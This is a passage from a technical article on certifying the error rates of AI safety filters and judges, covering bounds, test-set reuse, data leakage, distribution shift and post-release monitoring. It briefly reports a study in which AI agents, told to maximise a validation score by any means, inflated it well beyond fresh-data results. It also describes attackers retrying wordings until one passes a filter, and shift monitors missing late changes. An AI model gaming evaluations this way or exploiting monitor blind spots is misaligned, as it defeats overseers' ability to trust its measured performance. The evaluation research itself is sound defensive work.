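| Benchmark | Held out | LoRA errors | Held-out certificate for LoRA | Lowest LoRA-GT certificate |
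|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 79 (10%) | 9 | 19.1% | 36.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 134 (10%) | 16 | 17.6% | 25.8% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 290 (1%) | 34 | 15.3% | 17.8% |
| BeaverTails | 3,006 (1%) | 439 | 15.7% | 16.9% |

The held-out test beats the certificate on all four, even though the comparison sets the least accurate LoRA judge against the best LoRA-GT certificate. The figures assume that LoRA does as well with 90% or 99% of the training data as with all of it. They are also slightly optimistic because the researchers reported the LoRA settings with the lowest test error. The margin on Egida is large enough to cover both effects, since with 12 errors instead of 9, the certificate would be about 23%.

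### Does a release decision need an explanation?

Lamb and colleagues object that a held-out certificate doesn't explain why a model generalises. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) make the same objection in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, calling a validation set a "post hoc measurement" that gives little insight into why a model generalises.

This is a good reason for researchers to study training-data bounds, but someone deciding whether to release a judge mainly needs to know how often it will be wrong. The explanation could even mislead them, because a longer description may allow a larger gap between training error and true risk, but only the true risk affects users. LoRA's descriptions were thousands of times longer than LoRA-GT's, yet LoRA had a lower test error in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

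Complexity isn't needed to choose settings either. When Lamb and colleagues selected LoRA-GT adaptors for the smallest Llama Guard by certificate, the average test error was 21.7%. It was 20.9% when they selected them by error on a held-out tenth of the data.

A training-data certificate has one practical advantage for a release decision. A team that has tuned its model on all its labelled data has no valid test set left, but it can still compute a description-length certificate.

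### What the impossibility theorems exclude

According to García-Pérez and colleagues, the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks are still much weaker than estimates from an ordinary train/test split. Three theoretical results show that better proofs can close this gap only in some cases.

Many training-data bounds rely on uniform convergence. They limit the gap between training error and true risk at once, on the same dataset, for all the classifiers that a procedure might return. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) constructs a case where this approach fails. Each input has a few coordinates that determine the label and a huge number that contain only noise. One pass of gradient descent gives a linear classifier. On a training example, the informative coordinates add 4 to the correct label's score and the memorised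 noise adds about 32. On a new example, the noise adds almost nothing, so the informative coordinates determine the prediction and the classifier is nearly always right.

If we reverse the noise in every training example, the score becomes 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier gets all of them wrong. But the reversed dataset was exactly as likely as the original. A bound that holds for all likely datasets and classifiers at once must therefore cover this classifier paired with the reversed dataset, so its margin is close to 100%. Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds are nearly vacuous here too, and they find the same behaviour in a wide neural network trained to separate two concentric spheres.

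They also measured some bounds based on the size of a network's weights. On MNIST, with training on one image at a time, these bounds grew with the training set. At the measured rates, sixteen times as much data would make the bounds more than six times as large while cutting the test error by about two thirds. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

The theorem does not rule out a certificate for a simplified model. Setting the noise weights to zero leaves a classifier with few parameters and a good bound. Nagarajan and Kolter object that this doesn't fully explain the original classifier, and they prove that uniform convergence can't extend the bound to it. A surrogate certificate can extend the bound because it also uses fresh inputs, and a held-out test works as well.

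Suppose a filter gives each text a score and flags those above a cut-off. If a perfect cut-off exists, a modest number of examples is enough to find a good one. Livni and Moran (2020) prove in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* that PAC-Bayes can't show this in general. Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2021) restate the result in *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*. In their version, every learning algorithm has some distribution for which either the KL divergence is arbitrarily large or the true risk is above 25%, even if the prior depends on the distribution.

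The theorem requires a sufficiently fine scale of possible cut-offs, as the finite version in *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) makes explicit. On a computer, a uniform prior over all 64-bit cut-offs adds at most 44.4 to the penalty, so with 1,000 examples and no errors the certificate is about 5.0% at δ = 0.05. Stable compression avoids the problem. The cut-off can be the score of the lowest-scoring harmful text, so the compression set has one member and the certificate is about 0.7%.

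In another approach, Grünwald and colleagues let the prior depend on the training examples mixed with an equal number of imaginary "ghost" examples, without revealing which are which. For suitable algorithms, the KL term is then at most d ln(2n), where n is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For cut-offs, d is 1, so the term is at most 7.6 for 1,000 examples.

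Gastpar and colleagues prove that no bound computed from the training set and the trained classifier can be tight for all algorithms and distributions if the training set has at most d/2 examples. Suppose there are 1,000 photographs with arbitrary labels, and half of them are used for training. One procedure always returns the same fixed classifier, which happens to be right about every photograph. Another fits the training half and guesses the rest, so it errs on about a quarter of all photographs. Both procedures can return the same classifier from the same training set, so for at least one kind of procedure, any estimate must be wrong by about 12.5 percentage points or more in roughly half of the cases.

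Knowing the algorithm isn't always enough to estimate its risk accurately. If the algorithm learns some distributions well, then under certain conditions no estimate is accurate for all distributions. In one example with eleven labels, the best possible estimate is within 45 percentage points of the true risk at most 60% of the time.

A certificate can still be tight on a particular problem, and a low one always is, because a certificate of 5% can be at most five points too high. The first theorem also doesn't apply to very small families. There are at most 2⁸⁰ adaptors of 80 bits, so their VC dimension is at most 80, far below Egida's 792 examples. None of the three results applies to held-out tests, because those tests use data that didn't train the model. The random coreset, which gave the lowest surrogate certificates, is a held-out test in this sense.

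### A rule for choosing

The default should be a held-out test with binomial tail inversion. About 150 examples are enough to certify an error rate of at most 15% for a judge that errs on 10% of them. If the company can collect that many fresh labels, or hold out that many existing ones without losing much accuracy, it should do so and train whatever model works best.

A training-data certificate is better than a held-out test if the whole dataset has at most a few hundred examples and a very simple adaptor is accurate enough, or if no untouched examples remain. The company can estimate C before training from the planned description length, then use the formula for m to see how large a held-out test would match the certificate. If its training procedure is stable, it should also compute the stable compression certificate, which may be close to a held-out test even on a large dataset.

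The company can also compute both certificates and use the lower one, but the union bound requires it to split δ between them in advance. If each gets 0.025 instead of 0.05, the held-out certificate for 20 errors in 1,000 texts rises from 2.9% to 3.1%.

An unequal division is better if one certificate is likely to be tighter than the other. Giving 0.045 to the held-out test keeps its certificate at about 2.9%. The remaining 0.005 goes to the training-data certificate, which would rise by less than half a percentage point for the 80-bit adaptor on Egida.

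The two certificates can cover different models, one trained on all the data and the other only on the data outside the test set. The probability that both certificates are true is at least 1 − δ, so the company can look at both before deciding which model to release.

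## What can a valid certificate hide?

Suppose the company's filter has a valid certificate of 2%, and the texts it processes after release come from the same distribution as the certifying sample. The 2% is still an average over all texts and all kinds of error, measured against the reviewers' labels.

### Errors concentrated in one group

If 5% of the texts are in Spanish, a filter with a 2% certificate could be wrong about 40% of them and right about everything else, since 40% of 5% is 2%. In general, a certificate guarantees only that a group's error rate is at most the certificate divided by the group's share of the texts. If a group makes up 2% of the texts, a filter with a 2% certificate could be wrong about all of them.

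The company can instead count the errors in each group. Suppose the filter makes 20 errors on 1,000 test texts, 8 of them on the 50 Spanish texts and 12 on the other 950. The overall certificate at δ = 0.05 is 2.9%. If each group gets half of δ, the separate certificates are 29% for Spanish and 2.2% for the rest.

Certifying more groups only slightly raises the number of texts needed per group, but it can require many more labels in total. To certify an error rate of at most 5% in each of two groups, the filter must classify 72 texts per group without a mistake. With ten groups, δ is divided by ten and the number rises only to 104 per group. But a random sample needs about 1,440 texts to include 72 in Spanish. Language is visible before anyone labels a text, so the company can draw 72 Spanish texts at random and label only those. It can't do this for groups it doesn't record, such as users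 under 18. The company must also fix the groups in advance, because picking a group for its many or few errors is another choice made after seeing the data.

Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures*, point out that an i.i.d. sample usually reproduces such imbalances, so a model trained on it can have high error in small groups. They bound the worst-case weighted average of the groups' risks, where no group's weight may exceed 1/α times its usual share. In the first example, α = 0.5 lets the Spanish texts count for 10% instead of 5%, and the worst-case risk is 4%. With α = 0.05, they can count for 100%, and the worst-case risk is 40%. The PAC-Bayes bounds can also be minimised during training.

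### Missed harm and false alarms

If 4% of incoming texts are harmful, a filter with a true risk of 2% could miss half of them and never raise a false alarm. The remedy is again to certify the two error rates separately. About 40 of the 1,000 test texts are harmful. If the 20 errors are 12 missed harmful texts and 8 false alarms, the certificates, each using half of δ, are 47% for missed harmful texts and 1.6% for false alarms.

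The first number is so high because it comes from only 40 texts. At this rate, finding 1,000 harmful texts would mean labelling about 25,000. Labelling only the texts that the filter flags would take less work, but that sample would contain none of the harmful texts the filter missed.

A company can also build the distinction into training. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) analyses a method that, with high probability, keeps the error rate on one class below a chosen limit while making the error rate on the other class as low as it can. The method requires the observed error rate on the first class to stay below the limit by a margin that shrinks as 1/√m, where m is the number of training examples in that class. For problems with more than two classes, *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bound on Confusion Matrix for Multi-Class Classification* (2012)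 bounds the whole confusion matrix, which records how often each class is mistaken for each other class.

### Why a certificate can't cover each text

A user whose message was blocked may want to know how likely the filter is to be wrong about that message. No useful guarantee about a single message is possible without further assumptions. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) discusses this problem for methods that predict a set of possible answers. These methods can guarantee that the set contains the right answer on average over all inputs, but not for each input.

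For example, one filter might have a 2% chance of being wrong about any text, because the labels are slightly noisy. Another might always be wrong about 2% of texts, scattered without any pattern, and always right about the rest. If no text appears twice, no amount of test data can distinguish the two filters. But the error probability for a particular text is 2% with the first filter and either 0% or 100% with the second, so an interval for that probability has to allow for both cases.

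*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) calculates how wide such intervals must be. The intervals are for the probability of a yes-or-no label, which here can be "the filter was wrong". If that probability is 2% for every text, valid 95% intervals must be at least 20 percentage points wide on average. If it is 50%, they must be at least 95 points wide. These minimum widths don't shrink as the sample grows, and they apply even though the intervals need to be right for only 95% of texts on average.

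The company can get narrower intervals by assuming, for example, that similar texts have similar error probabilities, but the intervals can be wrong if the assumption is false. A certificate for each of a few large groups needs no such assumption.

### Errors of different severity

The zero-one loss counts every error equally, so the certificate would be the same whether the 20 errors were missed threats, false alarms or a mix. If the company can set a loss for each kind of error before the test, according to its severity, it can certify the average loss instead. Suppose a missed threat has a loss of 1 and a false alarm 0.1. The 12 missed threats and 8 false alarms then give an average loss of 0.0128 per text, and binary KL inversion gives an upper limit of 0.024. The limit would be 0.033 if all 20 errors were missed threats and 0.008 if all were false alarms.

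### Wrong labels

In their theory, Lamb and colleagues treat each label as the ground truth, but the people who label safety data make mistakes. If the filter is wrong about a text, either it disagrees with the label or the label is wrong too. The real error rate is therefore at most the certified rate plus the share of wrong labels. If the certified rate is 2% and 5% of the labels are wrong, the real error rate could be as high as 7%. A perfect filter tested with the same labels would appear to be wrong 5% of the time.

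To measure label error, the company can ask experts to recheck a random sample. If they find 4 wrong labels among 200, at most 4.5% of all labels are wrong, with 95% confidence. Adding this to the filter's 2.9% gives 7.4%, with at least 90% confidence. Comparing the filter with the experts directly is usually better. If the two disagree on 6 of the 200 texts, the certificate is 5.8% with 95% confidence, and it no longer depends on the original labels.

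Rechecking only the 20 texts on which the filter and the reviewers disagree is not enough, because a filter trained on the reviewers' labels may have learned their mistakes and would then agree with them on texts they mislabeled. The experts can also be wrong, so even the better certificate measures only agreement with more carefully made labels.

### Reusing a test set

If the company lists K filters, thresholds or bounds before the test and allows each one a failure probability of δ/K, the union bound makes it valid to keep the best result. With 100 thresholds, the limit for 20 errors in 1,000 texts rises from 2.9% to 3.9%.

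This correction fails if the company tests one filter, looks at the result and then designs the next. The second filter depends on the first result, so the union bound must cover every filter the company would have built after any possible result. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes the same problem in machine-learning competitions, where entrants see their score after each attempt. The table shows the effect for ten filters tested on the same 1,000 texts, with δ = 0.05.

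| How the company chooses the ten filters | Filters the bound must cover | Certificate for 20 errors |
|---|---|---|
| All fixed in advance | 10 | 3.4% |
| Each after yes-or-no answers about the earlier ones | 1,023 | 4.3% |
| Each after the exact error counts of the earlier ones | about 10²⁷ | 11.3% |

If the developers also read the misclassified texts, the number of possible filters is far larger still.

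These are worst-case corrections, but the harm can be real. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. Their simulated analyst kept features that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, combined 500 of them into a classifier, and tested it on the same held-out examples. The classifier's measured accuracy was over 63%, so an ordinary held-out certificate would have put its error rate below 38%, when the true rate was 50%.

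Their remedy, Thresholdout, limits what the analyst learns from the held-out data. If a classifier's results on the training and held-out sets are close, the analyst sees only the training result. Otherwise the analyst sees the held-out result with random noise added. Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in the simulation, but with settings less strict than the proof requires.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder also limits what the test reveals. It publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set amount, and otherwise repeats the old one. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, reduce the answer to one bit, which indicates whether the new model is better than the best so far. With 5,000 validation examples and 50 attempts, their simplest bound has a margin of 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh successive improvement,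 at δ = 0.05. In their tests, AI agents that developed models on their own did at least as well with one-bit answers as with full scores, so the restriction seems to do little harm.

Ordinary reuse of benchmarks has caused less overfitting than the theory allows. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) summarises the earlier evidence. When researchers collected new test sets for well-known image benchmarks, accuracy changed but the models' relative progress was largely preserved. A study of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions found little severe overfitting.

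Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect by training 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 training settings and compared the best one on the validation set with the best one on the test set. On CIFAR-10, the same settings were best on both sets in nearly half of the runs. Choosing settings on the test set inflated accuracy on every benchmark, but the average gain was smaller than the normal variation between runs in 20 of the 24 comparisons in their main results, and model rankings barely changed.

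Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should feel free to tune on the test set if they disclose it. That may be reasonable for ranking models, but a certificate is a claim about one model's error rate. Even if tuning inflates the test result by less than the variation between runs, the inflation can still be larger than the certificate's margin.

Two recent results also suggest that past experience may be too reassuring. When Bertran and colleagues gave their agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, the validation result was more than 10% better than on fresh data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Allouah and Duchi show that reuse is riskier when a benchmark reports several criteria, because a model can be the best in many ways and each new "best" reveals something about the test data. In the worst case, the required test set size grows exponentially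 with the number of criteria, up to a limit set by the number of submissions. When they deliberately attacked four language-model benchmarks, the attacker's model came first on the reused data but not on fresh data in 95% of trials with detailed feedback, and in 49% with a single score. Separate certificates for groups and error types have the same drawback if the company keeps adjusting its filter to improve them.

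The simplest protection is a test set used only to evaluate the final model. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and, after using one, treating it only as a validation set.

### Test examples in the training data

The company may follow all these rules and still start from a language model that was trained on some of its test texts. Suppose the training data included half of the 1,000 texts, and the model memorized their labels. A filter built on this model that errs on 4% of new texts will make about 20 errors, all on the other 500, and receive a certificate of 2.9%.

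Description-length and PAC-Bayes certificates can both hide a model's memorisation of the certifying examples. A short adaptor on top of such a model will appear to generalise well, because the memorised labels are in the decoder and don't count towards the description length. Lamb and colleagues say the backbone may contain knowledge about the data distribution but must be independent of the certifying sample. They say they are "not aware" of their benchmarks being in the backbones' training data. Outsiders can't easily check for such overlap. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists Qwen3Guard's training data as 1.19 million in-house examples and Llama Guard 3's as one public dataset plus in-house data.

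Leakage is common enough to take seriously. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models on 20 benchmarks by letting them continue writing after they had answered a question. Some reproduced other test questions, with the correct answers, that were not in their input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming benchmark HumanEval and 85% of the science questions in OpenBookQA. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the figures were 9% and zero. None of the 20 is a safety-labelling benchmark, so the results don't show that Lamb and colleagues' certificates are wrong. The test counted only complete, nearly verbatim copies, so a low figure doesn't rule out that a model was trained on the questions.

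Data leakage also occurs outside public benchmarks. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the common pitfalls that the certification company TÜV Austria and its partners encountered when applying their audit catalogue.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* corrects for leaks by counting every leaked example as an error. ERNIE's score on HumanEval then falls from 100% to 4%. This correction is probably too harsh, since the model might have solved some of those problems anyway. In the company's case, it would give a certificate of about 55%. If the company knows which 500 texts were in the training data, it can discard them and certify the filter on the rest, which gives 5.8% for unseen texts. Usually it doesn't know, so the safest test texts are ones written after the backbone was finished.

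### What δ does and does not measure

Even with clean data and correct labels, δ is not the probability that a certified filter is worse than its certificate. Suppose 1,000 companies each test one filter on their own 1,000 texts. The true risk is 3% for 980 of the filters and 1% for the other 20. About 32 of the worse filters will make 20 errors or fewer by luck and receive a certificate below 3%, which is false because their true risk is 3%. Nearly all of the 20 better filters will also receive a certificate below 3%. So about 60% of the certificates below 3% are false, compared with about 3% of all 1,000 certificates.

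A customer who looks only at the low certificates therefore can't rely on the 95%. To work out the probability that a particular filter is bad, the customer would need to know how many good and bad filters there were to begin with, which isn't in the certificate. The alternative is to compute every certificate with δ/1,000, so that they are all true at once with 95% confidence. The lowest error rate that can be certified for a filter with twenty errors is then 4.3%.

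Most of the false certificates in this example understate the risk only slightly. A filter with a true risk of 4% would make 20 or fewer errors in only about one of every 3,000 tests.

A high certificate is not evidence of a bad filter. A filter that labels ten out of ten texts correctly gets a certificate of 26%, however good it is. The LoRA safety judges had vacuous certificates but were more accurate than the LoRA-GT judges. To show that a filter is bad, the company needs a lower limit on its risk, which the binomial calculation also provides. At 95% confidence, this limit is 1.3% for 20 errors in 1,000 texts and zero for the ten correct answers.

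## What happens when deployment data differ from the certified data?

A certificate covers only the distribution that produced the certifying sample. If the texts change after release, the certificate still holds for the old texts but no longer bounds the error rate that users experience.

### How far the risk can rise

Suppose the company's filter misclassifies 2% of texts. If the new distribution contains only texts from that 2%, the filter is wrong every time. Even a filter with a true risk of zero could fail on every text if a new moderation policy reversed all the correct labels.

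A guarantee for new data therefore needs a limit on the change. The simplest limit uses the total variation distance t, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to the same event. "The filter is wrong" is one such event, so its probability rises by at most t:

new risk ≤ old risk + t.

If the certificate is 2.9% and t is 3%, the new risk is at most 5.9%. No smaller limit is possible without further information, because the change could replace texts that the filter gets right with texts it gets wrong.

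Finding t is hard. Two samples of messages have few texts in common even if they come from the same distribution, so comparing them can't prove that t is small. But the company may know what caused the change. If a new product will supply at most 3% of the texts and the rest stay the same, t is at most 3%, whatever the new product's users write. For large changes the limit is usually too pessimistic. If t is 30%, the limit is 33%, even if the filter handles the new texts perfectly.

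### Reweighting when only the inputs change

A tighter bound is possible under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the correct label for each input stays the same. In the earlier test of 1,000 texts, the filter made 8 errors on 50 Spanish texts and 12 on the other 950. Suppose the Spanish share rises from 5% to 20% after release, with no other change. Each Spanish text in the test should then count 0.20/0.05 = 4 times, and each of the others 0.80/0.95 = 0.84 times. The weighted error rate is (8 × 4 + 12 × 0.84)/1,000, or 4.2%, instead of 2%.

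The weight w(x) is the density ratio, the probability of input x under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. The method relies on the identity

new risk = average of w(x) × loss over the old distribution.

To get a certificate, the company first divides the weighted losses by the largest weight so that they lie between 0 and 1. It then applies binary KL inversion and multiplies the result by the same weight. At δ = 0.05, this gives 8.2%. With only two groups, the company can also combine their separate certificates of 29% and 2.2%, which gives 0.20 × 29% + 0.80 × 2.2% = 7.6%.

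Large weights make the bound much looser. If only 0.1% of the old texts had been Spanish, each would have a weight of 200. A test of 1,000 texts would contain about one of them, and even a perfect score would certify only that the error rate is at most 200 × 0.3% = 60%. The effective sample size, which is the number of examples divided by the average squared weight, measures this effect. It is about 680 in the first example and 25 in the second.

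If the company caps the weights, it must count the missing weight as errors. With a cap of 4 in the second example, the missing weight is 0.1% × 196 = 19.6%, and the certificate after a perfect test falls from 60% to about 21%. Labelling a few dozen new Spanish texts would probably help more. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, by Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, gives learning guarantees for weights with no upper limit, requiring only that the average squared weight be bounded.

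Reweighting fails if the new distribution contains inputs that could not occur in the old one, because no old example can represent them. The company also needs the density ratio, which is easy to find for two languages but hard for free text. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (Enabe and Provasi, 2026) estimates the ratio with a neural network. Its bound on the new risk is the sum of the weighted training error, a PAC-Bayes penalty and a term for the error in the estimated ratio. The weighted loss must lie between 0 and 1, and the estimated ratio must not depend on the certifying data.

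For losses between 0 and 1, the last term is at most the average gap between the true and estimated ratios. But the true ratio is unknown, so the bound is a certificate only if the company has a separate guarantee on that gap. Enabe and Provasi also tested their method on real tabular data, where the fixed-sample bound failed one coverage check. They trace the failure to a change in the labels, which reweighting by inputs can't correct.

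### Attackers who study the filter

An attacker can deliberately cause the worst case. Someone who can query the filter may try hundreds of wordings until one gets through, then send it thousands of times. The certificate assumes that the distribution was fixed before the test, but here the distribution depends on the filter's mistakes.

For images, certificates exist against attackers who can make only small changes. Many use randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. Suppose there are two classes, the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the winning answer has probability p. Then no change smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. For σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, this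 bound is 1.16.

This guarantee covers one image at a time. Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues combine smoothing with PAC-Bayes to cover new images (*Non-vacuous generalization bounds for adversarial risk in stochastic neural networks*). They bound the adversarial risk, the probability of an error on a new image that an attacker may change by up to a fixed distance. They compute the bound from the training data alone and report the first non-vacuous results of this kind, for randomised networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

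These certificates don't apply to open-ended attacks on a text filter. An attacker can translate a threat, hide it in a story or spread it over several messages, and no small distance covers all of these changes. Measuring distance between numerical representations of texts doesn't solve the problem, because inserting "not" may change the correct label while barely changing the representation. The attacker also doesn't have to start from a text in the certified distribution.

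The company can still certify its filter against one particular attack program. It freezes both, runs the program on 1,000 fresh harmful texts, counts how many get past the filter, and applies binomial tail inversion to that count. The program may query the filter any number of times, provided it processes each text separately. The result doesn't cover a better attack program that appears later.

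### Changes that void a judge's certificate

A judge's certificate also depends on the model that writes the responses, so it can become invalid even if the judge stays the same. According to Lamb and colleagues, the certificate no longer holds if that model, the decoding procedure (such as the sampling temperature), the system prompt or the distribution of prompts changes.

A routine model update or one new sentence in the system prompt can therefore void the certificate. The judge may still work just as well, but the old certificate doesn't show that it does. The certificate covers adversarial prompts only as part of the certified distribution, so the Egida certificates apply to that benchmark's mix of jailbreak attempts, not to new kinds.

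According to Lamb and colleagues, recertifying a fixed adaptor takes one pass over labelled data from the new distribution. This can require fewer labelled examples than the original certificate, because the new examples can serve as a held-out test. If a judge gets 16 of 100 new examples wrong, binomial tail inversion gives an upper bound on risk of about 23%, compared with 36% to 40% for the original certificates on Egida's 792 examples.

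### Looking at the data repeatedly

After release, the company may label a few texts every day and recompute its bound each time. But an ordinary certificate with δ = 0.05 covers only one check, on a sample whose size was fixed in advance. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, notes that a fixed-sample test repeated indefinitely eventually gives a false alarm, even if the model never changes.

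An anytime-valid bound holds at every sample size at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. A simple one follows from the union bound if the look after n texts is allowed a failure probability of δ/(n(n + 1)). These probabilities add up to δ, because 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … = 1. For 20 errors in 1,000 texts, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 2.9% for a single planned look to 5.4%. If the company plans only ten looks, the limit is 3.4%, the same as for a choice among ten filters.

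*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (Li and Long, 2026) applies the same division to PAC-Bayes. Its bound replaces ln(2√n/δ) with ln(2√n · n(n + 1)/δ). In the earlier example with 30,000 texts and a KL divergence of 500, this adds 20.6 to the numerator and raises the certificate from 5.7% to 5.8%. The company could check the certificate after every text, stop whenever it liked and choose any posterior at that point. But the theorem assumes that all the examples come from one distribution, so it does not cover a change in the data.

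### A sequential test for harmful changes

Many changes in the data do no harm, so raising an alarm for every change would waste effort. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) test only for a harmful rise in risk.

1. Before release, compute an upper bound U on the filter's risk from a labelled test, with failure probability δ₁.
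2. Choose a tolerance ε, the largest acceptable rise.
3. After each newly labelled text, compute a lower bound L on the running risk, the average risk over all texts labelled since release. This bound must hold at every step at once, with failure probability δ₂.
4. Raise an alarm if L is greater than U + ε.

If both bounds hold and the running risk has never risen by more than ε, L can't exceed U + ε. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most δ₁ + δ₂, however long the test runs. The texts must be independent, but each may come from a different distribution.

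Suppose the company sets δ₁ = δ₂ = 0.025. Its 20 errors in 1,000 texts give U = 3.1%, so with a tolerance of two percentage points the alarm level is 5.1%. If the error rate is 10% from the first day, a lower bound computed by binary KL inversion with the shares δ₂/(n(n + 1)) crosses that level after about 900 labelled texts. Podkopaev and Ramdas use tighter bounds, which should need fewer labelled texts.

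A late change takes much longer to detect. If the error rate jumps from 2% to 10% after 5,000 labelled texts, the running risk doesn't reach 5.1% until about 3,200 more have arrived, so no valid test of the running risk can be expected to detect the change sooner. One remedy is to start a new test at every text and act on the first alarm from any of them. This weakens the guarantee, because false alarms will eventually occur. The average wait for the first is at least 1/δ texts, where δ is the failure probability of each test. For an average of at least 10,000 texts between a release and its first false alarm, the company would need δ = 0.0001.

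Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean MNIST digits and tested whether distorting the digits raised its error rate by ten percentage points. Only shifting their position, which leaves them looking almost normal to a person, consistently raised it that much. A monitor that responded to visible changes would therefore have raised alarms for the wrong distortions.

The labels may arrive late, but they must come from a random sample of all traffic, not only from flagged texts. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence of safety, since L may be low simply because there are few labels.

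### Monitoring with few labels or none

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the labels with a second model that predicts where the first one is likely to be wrong. The method uses labelled data before release to choose a cut-off for these predictions, then counts how often the predictions for new inputs exceed it. The limit on false alarms holds only if inputs that are above the cut-off but handled well by the first model do not become more common after release. A wave of harmless new slang could break this assumption. On US census data from different states and years, the method detected 48% of the harmful changes, and about 2% of its alarms were false.

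*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's own uncertainty instead of a second model, and also covers models that keep adapting after release. Its assumption is weaker because it allows uncertain but correct answers to become more common, as long as the increase is no larger than the share of answers that are confident but wrong. Without labels, however, the company can't check either assumption on the new data.

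A few human labels remove the need for such assumptions. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use another model to label most of the inputs and human labels to correct for its mistakes. Suppose the filter disagrees with the labelling model on 6% of a large sample. On 100 texts that humans also labelled, the filter disagrees with the human labels on 8 and with the model's labels on 5. The corrected estimate of the filter's error rate is 6% + 8% − 5% = 9%. This estimate is right on average however bad the labelling model is, so the limit on false alarms holds without assumptions about that model. A better labelling model makes the estimate less variable.

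In one test on a question-answering language model, each step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled questions. Harder questions began at step 200, and the risk passed the allowed level at step 280. The method that combines true labels with labels from a model raised an alarm at about step 500, or at step 450 on average when GPT-4.1 was the labelling model. The method that uses true labels alone raised an alarm at about step 530. The model's labels therefore shortened the delay, but by much less than the delay that remained. In a similar test on images, both methods raised an alarm in the period studied, while the label-free method of Schirmer and colleagues did not.

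Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tested label-free monitoring on Llama Guard 3. They trained small linear models on its internal state to estimate when its answers were wrong, then slowly mixed in texts from ten harm categories that these models had not seen. The monitor detected the change in all 100 runs, typically when 11.5% of incoming texts came from the new category and about 420 such texts had arrived. It also raised 14 false alarms in 90 runs without any change. These rates are measured, with no guarantee. A standard test that compared the classifier's earlier and later scores also detected all 100 changes, slightly later but with no false alarms.

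Sandoval and Topcu introduced several new categories one after another and recalibrated the monitor after each repair. In two of the five sequences, the last category raised no alarm. The earlier attacks had become part of the monitor's normal traffic, and the last category didn't change the counts enough to trigger an alarm. Without an alarm, nobody labelled those texts, so the experiment can't show whether the missed change was harmful.

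## How are certificates used in deciding whether to release a model?

A certificate can turn a release decision into a pass-or-fail test. The company sets the highest error rate it will accept and releases the filter only if the certified rate is no higher. A filter whose true risk is above that limit can pass only if its certificate is false, which happens with probability at most δ.

### A release test for the filter

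1. **Define the operating distribution.** The company writes down which texts the filter will process and how it will draw a random sample of them.
2. **Set the requirements.** It fixes the acceptable error rates, δ and the sample size before anyone sees a result.
3. **Freeze the filter.** This includes the weights, the numerical precision, the cut-off for flagging a text and any instructions to a language model.
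4. **Sample and label.** Reviewers label fresh texts without seeing the filter's answers.
5. **Compute.** The company counts the errors and applies binomial tail inversion.
6. **Report.** It publishes the counts along with the certificate.
7. **Name the triggers.** It lists in advance the changes that will require a new test.

The hardest step is setting the acceptable error rate, because regulators don't supply one. Levy and Perl (2026) write in *Bounding the Black Box* that neither the EU AI Act nor the other major frameworks for AI risk define acceptable risk as a number. They propose that a public authority set the acceptable failure rate before the test, so that engineers don't make this value judgement while measuring the system. Until that happens, the company has to choose its own limit, but it can work out how that limit would affect users. For example, if the filter processes a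 million texts a day and 4% are harmful, allowing it to miss up to 10% of the harmful texts means that up to 4,000 could get through each day.

Suppose the company requires a true risk of at most 3%, with δ = 0.05. In a test on 1,000 texts, the filter passes if it makes at most 20 errors. But a filter with a true risk of 2% makes more than 20 errors in 44% of such tests, so the company would often reject a filter that meets the requirement. With 2,200 texts, the limit is 52 errors, and a filter with a true risk of 2% passes about 90% of the time. In both tests, a filter with a true risk above 3% has at most a 5% chance of passing.

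The company also requires that the filter miss at most 10% of harmful texts, because a filter with a low overall error rate can still miss many of them.

| Requirement (δ = 0.05) | Test size | Errors allowed | Chance that a good filter passes |
|---|---|---|---|
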